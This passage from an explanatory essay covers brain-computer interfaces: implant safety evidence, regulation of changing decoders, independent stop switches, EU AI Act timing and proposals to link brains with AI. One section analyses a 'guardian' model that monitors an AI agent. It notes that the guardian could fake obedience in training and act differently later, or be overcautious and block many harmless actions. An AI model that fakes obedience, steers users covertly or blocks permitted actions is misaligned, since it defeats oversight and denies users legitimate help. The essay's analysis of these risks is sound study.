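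| The user can disconnect at any time | Access after disconnection | Persuade the user to stay connected | The added abilities, whenever the user disconnects |

These are good safeguards for a medical implant, and they do little to limit a patient who wants to speak or move a cursor. They would limit a merger with AI much more, because a read-only link that decodes on the device and has an off switch is essentially a better keyboard. It may be worth having, but it wouldn't let anyone think at the speed of a superhuman AI.

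### Would it arrive in time?

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and Noland Arbaugh received its first human implant on 28 January 2024, according to Vance in *The Merge*. Almost three years later, the company got permission to start its pivotal trial. AI moved much faster over the same decade. In 2016 a program beat a champion at the board game Go, and by 2026 a participant in a Neuralink trial could hand whole computer tasks to a general AI model.

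Merge Labs announced its funding in January 2026. If it took as long as Neuralink did, it would treat its first patient in about 2034 and start a pivotal trial near the end of 2036. Musk would consider trying to augment healthy people only after thousands of patients had used implants for years with minimal risk, though he also wants paralysed users to communicate faster than other people. Martins and colleagues estimate that the brain/cloud interface will come between 2039 and 2049. Blania, who began thinking about BCIs because AGI might come soon, expects his company's work to take "many years".

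Progress in this field also tends to come later than forecast. In August 2024, when two people had Neuralink implants, Musk hoped the number would reach ten by the end of the year. It was 12 in September 2025.

AI could shorten the research, and OpenAI says it will help Merge Labs with scientific models. But AI can't show in a month whether an implant will be safe for ten years. If inventing a brain-AI link requires very capable AI, people will have to control that AI before the link exists.

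Slowing AI development would allow more time to develop the technology for joining brains to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and expects people to "roll the dice" instead. It therefore counts a faster fusion of people and machines among the breakthroughs humanity needs to keep its grasp on the world. This explains why someone might want a merger soon, but it doesn't speed up the technology.

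### Would enough people accept it?

Phoenix expects brain chips to spread as smartphones did, with some people getting them early and others holding out until the advantages are too great to resist. But people can try a smartphone without surgery and stop using it if they dislike it.

Current demand for brain implants is hard to interpret. Neuralink had 10,000 people on its waiting list in September 2025, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Its trials recruit people with serious medical needs, so the list is weak evidence of what healthy people want. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 56 per cent of US adults thought that widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Opinions could change if the chips worked well, but so far healthy people have little reason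 to want one. In Mint's *From Musk to Meta*, Marcello Ienca said that stimulation through a headset can slightly improve concentration and memory. People would need a much larger improvement to keep pace with superhuman AI.

Mint also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until implants can enhance their intelligence, but a baby can't consent to an implant.

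It is also unclear how many people would need to be linked to AI to make it safer. If a few engineers used links to supervise AI, public acceptance would hardly matter, but everyone else would depend on those engineers. Musk's goal of spreading intelligence widely would require far more users, and a link that only the rich could afford would concentrate intelligence among them instead.

### Learning human values from the brain

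A more limited proposal is to use brain signals to teach AI what people value. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, suggests research directions that include training AI on brain data and trying to infer the brain's own objectives. Musk calls humans a possible "source of will" for AI, and his interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggests that an AI's objective could come from human motives.

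Using brain signals as feedback for AI systems is attractive because people can't always explain what they want, and the ratings they give are often hasty or polite. A brain signal might reveal unease about an answer that someone had marked as good.

However, present signals carry little information. In the image experiment described earlier, an EEG decoder judged whether people were satisfied with 80.7 per cent accuracy. If satisfied and dissatisfied responses are equally common, and the decoder is equally accurate on both, each judgement provides:

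1 + 0.807 log₂ 0.807 + 0.193 log₂ 0.193 ≈ 0.29 bits

Deliberately pressing a "yes" or "no" button provides nearly one bit of information. For someone who can press a button, EEG would be useful only if it provided information that the press doesn't.

Better sensors would still measure reactions, which can differ from a person's values. A smoker who is trying to quit may react strongly to a cigarette and still want help avoiding it. An AI that tried only to please the limbic system, as in Musk's benign scenario, would offer the cigarette. A better target would be what people endorse after reflection. Researchers could test whether brain data predict someone's considered opinion a week later better than that person's immediate rating does.

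People also disagree about values, and brain scans cannot determine whose values an AI should follow. Better information would not fully solve the alignment problem either, because an AI could know exactly what its user values and still pursue something else. A more detailed picture of the user would then make it more dangerous. Brain data therefore seem more useful as an additional check on an AI's behaviour than as the goal it tries to maximise.

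### What people want to preserve

Experiments could settle several of these disputes, including whether faster links improve oversight and whether an AI can steer a user without the user noticing, but not which changes to a person would count as a loss.

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that if AI components gradually replaced much of someone's brain, the original person might cease to exist, even if the result behaved the same way and claimed to be them. Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern of information that could continue in another material. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied, and two copies can't both be the original person. She adds that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, which is partly a factual question. Her objection applies directly to a synthetic neocortex that does most of someone's thinking, but barely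 to an implant that moves a cursor.

In a 2017 post, Sam Altman described the choice as either a successful merge or fading into a branch of the evolutionary tree. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even the merge, his good outcome, would mean the extinction of our species. The two sides could agree on every biological detail of the merged beings and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

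The same conflict arises over privacy. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites Nita Farahany's argument that people must be able to think unobserved to have an identity of their own, and that they will censor their thoughts if others can watch them. Martins and colleagues look forward to "transparent shadowing", in which perhaps millions of people could experience part of a willing host's life through the host's senses. They hope it would increase empathy and reduce racism and war, and they want to screen out the host's private inner speech. Researchers could measure whether shadowing made people kinder or made hosts censor their thoughts, but people would still disagree about how much privacy to give up for greater empathy.

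## Oversight before, during and after use

People who disagree about merging with AI can still agree on how to supervise the implants now in trials. Regulators and ethics boards do most of their work before a device reaches its users. But supervision has to continue during and after use, because a decoder keeps changing after approval and a user may still have electrodes in their brain after the manufacturer has closed.

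### What the trials have shown so far

In October 2026, Tu reviewed the evidence on the safety of implanted BCIs. The longest record comes from BrainGate, a US trial of electrodes that penetrate the cortex and connect to a computer through a socket in the skin. Investigators followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days and recorded 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or socket. In SWITCH, a trial of Synchron's Stentrode, four people had eight mild effects in a year, such as bruising and anaemia, and all cleared up without treatment.

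Both trials had about two events per person per year, but this similarity means very little. The operation itself caused several of the SWITCH events, so a second year without events would have halved the rate even though the device was the same. Tu therefore chose not to pool the figures.

Trials this small also cannot rule out uncommon harms. If each person has a probability r of some complication, the chance that none of n people has it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest r that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases is:

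r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

No BrainGate participant had a deep infection from the device that required hospital treatment, intravenous antibiotics or removal. But there were only 14 participants, so the true risk could be as high as 19 per cent. Scans in SWITCH showed no clots or blockages in the veins that held the device, but with only four people, the true risk could be as high as 53 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 people without a single case, and even the broader of the two patient counts that Tu cites is only 214.

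Tu finds other gaps besides the small, overlapping study groups mentioned earlier. Damage to tissue or electrodes usually stays hidden until a surgeon removes the implant or the person dies. One study of 980 electrodes, taken from three people after about three to six years, found damage to coatings, insulation and tips. The damage matched electrical performance more closely in some types of electrode than in others, so a steady signal doesn't prove that an electrode is intact. Records also tend to stop when a person stops using the device, even though some of the hardest decisions begin then.

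Researchers have also measured decoding much more often than its effect on people's lives. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of 112 studies, found that 69.6 per cent reported on decoding and only 17.9 per cent assessed clinical outcomes. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (2026) recommends comparing implants with existing aids such as eye trackers, on measures including speed in natural conversation, daily hours of use, repeat operations and the burden on carers. This seems the right comparison for anyone who can still use an eye tracker, because the tracker requires no surgery.

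### One record from baseline to end of use

Tu proposes that clinicians keep a single continuous record for each person.

| Stage | What the team records | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Symptoms, medication, present communication aids and a tested fallback | Separates later effects of the device from those of the disease |
| Surgery | Exact hardware, final position and any departure from the plan | Shows what the person actually received |
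| Early recovery | Healing, infection, seizures and new weakness | Catches immediate harm |
| Long-term use | Symptoms, hours of use, software versions and reliance on the device | Reveals gradual change |
| New problem | When it began, the tests, the treatment and the response time | Helps to find the cause |
| End of use | Whether the implant came out, stayed in unused or lost its support | Keeps track of risks that remain |

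Every implant would share this small core, and each type would add its own items: the skin around a socket, clots and anti-clotting drugs for a device in a vein, and every setting a stimulator delivers. The framework also treats the loss of a function as a possible safety problem. If a speech implant stops and its user has no other way to call for help, the interruption is dangerous even if an engineer can fix it in ten minutes.

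Nobody has tested the framework yet. Tu wants several hospitals to try it and measure missed problems, false alarms and the time from a warning to a clinical review. Tu thinks the present evidence doesn't justify a common schedule of visits or a common threshold for removing an implant. For now, the framework is a sound guide to what clinicians should write down, and clinicians still make the treatment decisions.

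### Independent testing and consent

A developer who chooses the test sentences, the participants and the version of the decoder can get a good result without cheating. An outside laboratory should therefore write its own sentences, run the tests described earlier on the exact version that users will get, and publish the failures as well as the average result.

How much outside scrutiny a product gets depends on how its maker sells it. *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom* (Mahieu, 2025) contrasts medical devices, which independent "notified bodies" assess before sale in the EU, with consumer headsets, which need to meet only general product-safety and digital rules. Consumer firms make up 60 per cent of companies that work entirely on neurotechnology. EU medical device rules also cover consumer equipment that sends current or magnetic fields through the skull to alter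 brain activity, which narrows the gap a little. The gap is widest for headsets that only record brain activity or that respond with sound.

Consent also requires more than a signature before surgery. A person who can't speak should give it through an aid they already use, because the new device has not yet been shown to convey their wishes. Before surgery, they should know who would pay to remove the device, how long the company has promised to support it, and what they would use if it stopped working. Adding an AI agent to a speech implant changes who chooses the steps of a task, so the user should consent again before the agent is switched on.

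Consent to later updates may not be very free. Someone who depends on an implant to talk can hardly refuse an update if refusing means losing their voice. The company should keep the earlier version available to people who decline, unless that version has a serious security flaw.

### Approving software that will change

An implant's electrodes stay the same for years, but its decoder may change every day. Requiring a regulator to approve each recalibration would make the device unusable, but if the regulator reviewed none of them, the decoder in use could soon have little in common with the one it had examined.

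Since 2022, US law has offered a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one and limit the risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For a speech decoder, a plan might allow weekly refitting on sentences the user has confirmed. Connecting the decoder to an agent that spends money would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

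The test in such a plan needs a fixed baseline. Suppose each update passes if word accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. A decoder that starts at 97 per cent could pass 20 updates in a row and end at 77 per cent. Also comparing each update with the originally approved version would prevent this decline, provided the comparison uses recent recordings, since old ones wouldn't reflect signal drift.

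Different rules apply to implants still in trials. A company needs the FDA's permission for a significant change to the device or the study, but can make some smaller changes and notify the agency within five working days. The cloud adds a difficulty under either set of rules, because the supplier of a general AI model can change it without touching the implant. A BCI company should have a contract that fixes the model's version and gives the company time to test a replacement.

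### Following the device in daily use

A log is useful only if it links each event to the software version running at the time. Suppose a user had three unwanted messages in 300 days with one decoder and three more in 30 days with its successor. The combined rate is one every 55 days, but the rate rose from one every 100 days with the first decoder to one every 10 with the second, which is good reason to withdraw the new version. Tu recommends recording the start and stop dates of every version and how long the person actually used it.

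Tu's framework combines scheduled visits with responses to complaints, because visits alone can miss a sudden problem and complaints alone can miss a slow one. A seizure, fever, broken wound or new weakness needs immediate medical attention. A change in an electrode's readings can wait while the measurement is repeated under the same conditions and engineers check the power, connections and software. If the change persists or nobody can explain it, a clinician should examine the person, since technical checks cannot rule out tissue injury.

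Reporting rules focus on severe harm. In the United States, a manufacturer with a device on sale generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. If a decoder turned "can't take these pills" into "can take these pills", the error might have to be reported, but an error that produced an insulting message to a friend almost certainly wouldn't. Companies should log and share these lesser errors too, because each has so few users that a pattern could take years to emerge.

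The FDA's public database of reports can help reveal such patterns. It can't provide rates, as Tu points out, because it has no reliable record of how many people use each device or how long they have used it.

Small numbers of users also weaken a common safeguard for updates, releasing them to a few people first. If a fault affects one user in 50, a trial release to five people has only a 10 per cent chance of including anyone it affects (1 − 0.98⁵). Even a release to 30 people would miss it more often than not. Developers therefore have to test an update on each user's own stored recordings and watch that person closely for the first few days. They should also avoid changing the decoder, the language model and the agent all at once, because nobody could then tell which change caused a new fault.

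### A stop that does not depend on the decoder

A user who can stop the system only by thinking "stop" might have almost no protection when the decoder fails, because the command passes through the same decoder. Suppose the decoder behaves dangerously in one of every 1,000 hours of use, or about once every two months at 16 hours a day. If a separate stop switch fails one time in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, both will happen together about once in 100,000 hours of use, or once in 17 years.

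The switch could respond to a finger, an eyelid or the jaw, as long as it has its own sensor and connection. It should cut off the action directly by silencing the speaker, blocking outgoing messages or disabling the arm. Sending the decoder a request to stop would again make the user depend on the decoder. Users should still be able to call for help after using the switch, or they may be afraid to use it.

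People with ALS may gradually lose the movement that operates the switch, so carers should test it every week and look for a replacement before it fails completely. Someone who can't move at all may have no way to signal the machine independently of the decoder. In that case, the system needs both a switch for the carer and automatic limits. For example, an agent's permission could expire after each task or after a few minutes. But if the decoder can renew that permission, a fault might renew it endlessly, so the system should allow only a few renewals before a person has to check.

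An assessor can test all this by giving the decoder a false signal while an agent is working and timing how long the user takes to stop the agent. The test should cover the remote server as well as the device, because the agent may keep running after the screen goes blank.

### A second model as guardian

People can't check every decision an AI makes in milliseconds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose having another AI do part of the checking. The main model would decode brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian" model would check each action or data transfer and block or redirect any that broke its rules.

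The rules come from three parts of the fiduciary duty described earlier:

- Loyalty means putting the user's interests before the company's or an advertiser's, and disclosing conflicts of interest.
- Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, and supporting the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing them only with informed consent.

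In one of their examples, a robotic arm detects the brain preparing for a movement before the user is aware of it. The guardian would let the system use this signal to become more responsive once the user consciously tried to move, but would not let the arm start moving on the signal alone.

Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would rate the guardian's decisions in simulated situations, such as an advertiser's request for EEG data, and training would reward the choices they approved of. The guardian would also learn from examples of how professionals handle confidential information. A written "constitution" would give it fixed principles to check its decisions against, and testers would try to trick it before release. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the software cannot break a few simple rules, such as a ban on exporting raw recordings.

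Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report building or testing this design. They acknowledge that a guardian could learn to look obedient during training and behave differently later. It might also face a situation its training never covered. For example, if police demanded a patient's recordings, it might hand them over.

An overcautious guardian could block many more harmless actions than disloyal ones. If one proposed action in 10,000 is disloyal and the guardian wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it would block about 100 harmless actions for every disloyal one it could catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the guardian should usually warn the user or ask a question, and let them go ahead if they understand the risk. This respects the user's choices, but answering about 100 needless questions for each disloyal action would exhaust someone using a slow interface.

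### Who checks the guardian?

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Let p be the proportion of the main model's actions that are wrong and m the proportion of ordinary errors that the guardian misses. If a fraction c of the errors have a cause that affects both models, so that the guardian misses all of them, then:

errors that get through = p × [c + (1 − c) × m]

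If 1 in 100 of the actions a model proposes is wrong, and the guardian model that checks them misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones, then 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is wrong and gets through. This assumes the two models share no errors. If the guardian shares 30 per cent of the first model's errors, it misses all of those and 10 per cent of the rest, and the figure rises to 3.7 in 1,000. Even if the guardian caught every error it didn't share, the figure would only fall to 3 in 1,000.

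Shared errors seem quite likely, because a developer may build both models from the same foundation model, train them on the same recordings, or give them the same decoded text. In the pills example, the guardian would receive the sentence "I can take these pills" and approve it, since nothing about it is disloyal or indiscreet. To catch the mistake, the guardian would need other evidence of what the user meant, such as the decoder's second choice or a separate confirmation.

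Failing electrodes create a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect brain foundation models to fill in signals lost as sensors degrade, and warn that this could become fabrication. A guardian that received only the repaired signal could not detect how much of it the model had generated, so it should also receive a measure of the raw signal's quality.

A third model added to check the second would itself need checking. Ultimately, the checking has to rest on people and on simple limits that no model can change, such as a cap on spending or stimulation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose outside ethics boards, standard tests and continuous monitoring. An independent auditor could plant known violations every month, including some built to fool both models, and count how many the guardian catches. The auditor should be able to publish the results without the developer's approval.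 With these supports, a guardian could be a useful extra filter, but it isn't strong enough to justify giving an agent wider powers.

### Removal, continued support and company failure

*How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (2023), by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, describes how losing an implant can harm a patient. It discusses the Australian woman, mentioned earlier, who came to see her seizure-predicting implant as part of herself. She had received it in a trial run by the company NeuroVista, and its warnings gave her time to take medication or get somewhere safe. When the company ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant, but she had to have it removed.

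Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from her case that rules about data come too late once a device has changed someone's sense of self. The more immediate lesson is that the trial had no long-term plan for a participant who benefited. Removing the implant protected her from having a device that nobody would maintain, but it also took away the warnings she had received from it.

Curtis, in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, cites reports from 2022 of other patients left without support when the makers of their brain devices closed or withdrew it. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with such implants, but no general legal rule currently guarantees it. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists responsibility over the whole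 life of a device among the issues that do not fit neatly into any existing regulatory framework.

When use ends, the choice is usually between removing the implant and leaving it in place. Removing it means surgery, which carries new risks and may leave some parts behind. Leaving it in can restrict future MRI scans, and someone still has to watch for infection. The person and their doctors should discuss both options before the first operation and again when circumstances change, since the person may have become frail, making surgery more dangerous.

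Companies could set money aside for user support while they still have it. At an assumed $20,000 per person a year, supporting 30 people for five years would cost $3 million. Companies should keep the money in a separate fund that creditors can't claim. Whoever takes over support would also need the decoder's source code, each user's settings, spare parts and the right to release updates. For a cloud-connected implant, the company should install a local decoder that works without its servers, even if it is slower and less accurate. Without one, closing a server could leave people unable to communicate through implants that still work.

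### How the EU AI Act applies in late 2026

The EU AI Act could regulate much of neurotechnology even though it wasn't written for it, according to UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026), a university summary of recent legal research. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed the Act's timetable, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the dates.

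| Part of the Act | Applies from | Effect on systems that use neural data |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Could cover a BCI that secretly steered its user |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | February 2025 | Could cover headsets that infer an employee's or pupil's emotions |
| Transparency duties | August 2026 | People must know when an AI system is interacting with them or inferring their emotions |
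| High-risk rules for listed uses | December 2027 | Could cover emotion recognition elsewhere, and AI used in hiring |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | Should cover most AI-based medical implants |

Breaking one of the bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that work below a person's awareness, and the Act's preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one possible means. However, the ban applies only if the manipulation distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to do so. A BCI that made someone slightly more inclined to keep an app open might never meet that condition, even over several years. Colarocco adds that a company could use ordinary comparison tests to make a product addictive, without using anything the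 Act defines as AI.

The ban on emotion recognition has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Act also doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer could still use a headset to detect a tired driver. A score for "engagement" or "stress" is harder to classify, and companies have a reason to choose a name that keeps their product outside the ban.

The high-risk rules will require risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and security. They will not apply to most AI in implants until August 2028. A model already on the market by then will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A speech implant that went on sale in July 2028 and changed only by small recalibrations could remain exempt from them for years, although the medical device rules would still apply.

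The political deal behind the Omnibus also narrowed the rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or improve performance don't automatically count as high-risk if their failure creates no danger to health or safety. A company might argue that this describes the language model in a speech implant, but the argument would be weak because such a model can remove "not" from a message to a doctor. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies also no longer have to follow an official template when planning how to monitor a high-risk product after sale. The quality of these plans will therefore depend more on the company and whoever reviews them.

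### From devices to whole infrastructures

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks that rules for individual devices and data address only part of the problem. Its September 2026 statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, focuses on "neuro-AI infrastructures". The term covers the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business arrangements through which organisations collect brain data and reuse them in AI products.

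The argument is strongest for brain foundation models. Suppose five companies build devices on the same model, and the model works badly for people who take a certain drug. Each company may see one or two strange failures and blame the user's electrodes. A regulator that examined the shared model could find the common cause. A company that controlled such a model could also gain power over many products, and approval of a single device would not reveal this.

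ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations:

- EU data protection law should define and strengthen the protection of neural data and of conclusions drawn from them.
- Developers should create brain foundation models and the infrastructure around them responsibly.
- People should have protection against disproportionate control when others use their neural data in important decisions.
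- Europe should build public capacity to govern these infrastructures.
- The EU should check whether its existing laws fit neuro-AI systems.

The last recommendation seems the best place to start, because medical device, data protection, security and AI laws already overlap. The breadth of the approach is also a weakness, because when an infrastructure includes devices, business practices and institutions, it can be hard to identify who must fix a particular fault. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and wants governance to be proportionate to both present abilities and plausible future ones. A public register of brain foundation models, listing the products that depend on each, would be a modest first step that doesn't require predicting how far the technology will go.

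UNESCO's approach is wider but not legally binding. In November 2025 its 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which Curtis, a UNESCO director, calls the first global standard in the field. Twenty-four specialists prepared it, drawing on more than 8,000 contributions. Its principles include human dignity, mental privacy, cognitive liberty, accountability and meaningful human oversight, and they apply to consumer products as well as medicine.

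Governments that have no rules of their own can use a UNESCO recommendation as a starting point, and an ethics board can ask a developer to explain any departure from it. But the recommendation doesn't bind states as a treaty does, and it can't make a company repair an implant.

### Do heavy rules delay help?

Waiting also harms people who can't speak or move. Many people with ALS die within a few years of their first symptoms, so a device that arrives two years late will come too late for some of them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more generally that Europe's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time without fixing the problem.

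As an invented example, suppose an extra year of testing would halve the rate of serious injury from a speech implant from 4 to 2 per cent, and 500 people are waiting for one. The delay would spare 10 people a serious injury, but the group would lose up to 500 years of easier communication. A regulator that counted only the injuries would always choose to delay, even though the right choice would depend on how bad the injuries were and which other aids people had.

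Supporters of strict rules can answer that high standards build trust. A speaker quoted in the European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology* hopes Europe can lead through a "race to the top". This may work in the long run, but a small company still has to fund its next trial.

The dispute is easier to settle if the measures are considered separately. Logs, an independent stop and a support fund add cost but need hardly delay the first patient, whereas large comparative trials can delay treatment for thousands. A regulator could therefore require the first three measures from the start and allow limited early sales while the longer trials continue. China cleared the NEO implant after tests on 32 patients. By the earlier formula, a complication that none of the 32 had could still affect up to 9 per cent of later users. Early approval after so few tests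 can be reasonable for people with few alternatives, provided the company follows every later patient and the regulator is willing to withdraw the device, but it is much harder to defend for healthy people who want to type faster.

### A plan for a cloud-connected speech implant

The plan below is for an implant that decodes speech on a local computer and can pass requests to an AI agent in the cloud. All the thresholds are illustrative, and the clinical team would have to set them for each user and revise them as evidence accumulated.

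| Measure | Alarm level (illustrative) | Person informed | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, fever, broken wound or new weakness | Any occurrence | Carer and clinical team | Get medical help at once |
| Word errors in a short daily copying test | Above 10 per cent two days running | User and engineer | Check hardware, then recalibrate; revert if an update came first |
| Words produced during planned rest | More than one phrase an hour | User and carer | Turn off automatic speech; require confirmation |
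| Drift score | Above the user's own limit for 10 minutes | User and engineer | Run the copying test; pause the agent if errors are high |
| Electrodes with abnormal readings | 20 per cent, confirmed by a repeat test | Engineer and clinician | Find the cause; examine the user if none appears |
| Weekly test of the independent stop | One failure | User, carer and engineer | Suspend the agent until repaired; keep the call signal on |
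| Connection to the cloud | No reply for 5 seconds | User | Continue with local speech; agent stops before its next action |
| Agent's payments and messages | One without the user's definite "yes" | User, developer and outside reviewer | Suspend the agent, save the logs and correct the harm |
| Guardian's monthly test | Misses 1 of 20 planted violations | Developer and independent auditor | Limit the agent to drafting until retested |
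| Sign of an intruder | Any confirmed case | User, security team and regulator | Disconnect the cloud; keep local speech if safe |
| Company's support fund | Less than 24 months of costs | Users, clinics and regulator | Begin transfer to another provider |

The copying test raises an alarm only after failures on two consecutive days, to limit false alarms. If a healthy system has a 5 per cent chance of failing the test on any day, an alarm after every failure would go off about 18 times a year. Requiring a second failure cuts this to about once a year, if the days are independent, but delays the detection of a real fault by one day. That delay would be unacceptable for a seizure or an unauthorised payment, so those alarms respond to a single event.

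Several of these measures could intrude on the user's private life. The log can usually store counts, times and software versions without the user's words. The user should decide whether engineers may see a message that went wrong, and may refuse, as the woman with ALS did when she asked researchers not to log her messages at home. The team would then have to rely more on the copying test and on reports from carers.

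Each alarm also needs a named person who will answer it, including at night and on holidays. Before the user goes home, the team should rehearse at least three failures: a decoder that produces false words, a lost internet connection and a stop switch that doesn't work. If nobody responds in time during the rehearsal, the user should go home with the agent switched off.
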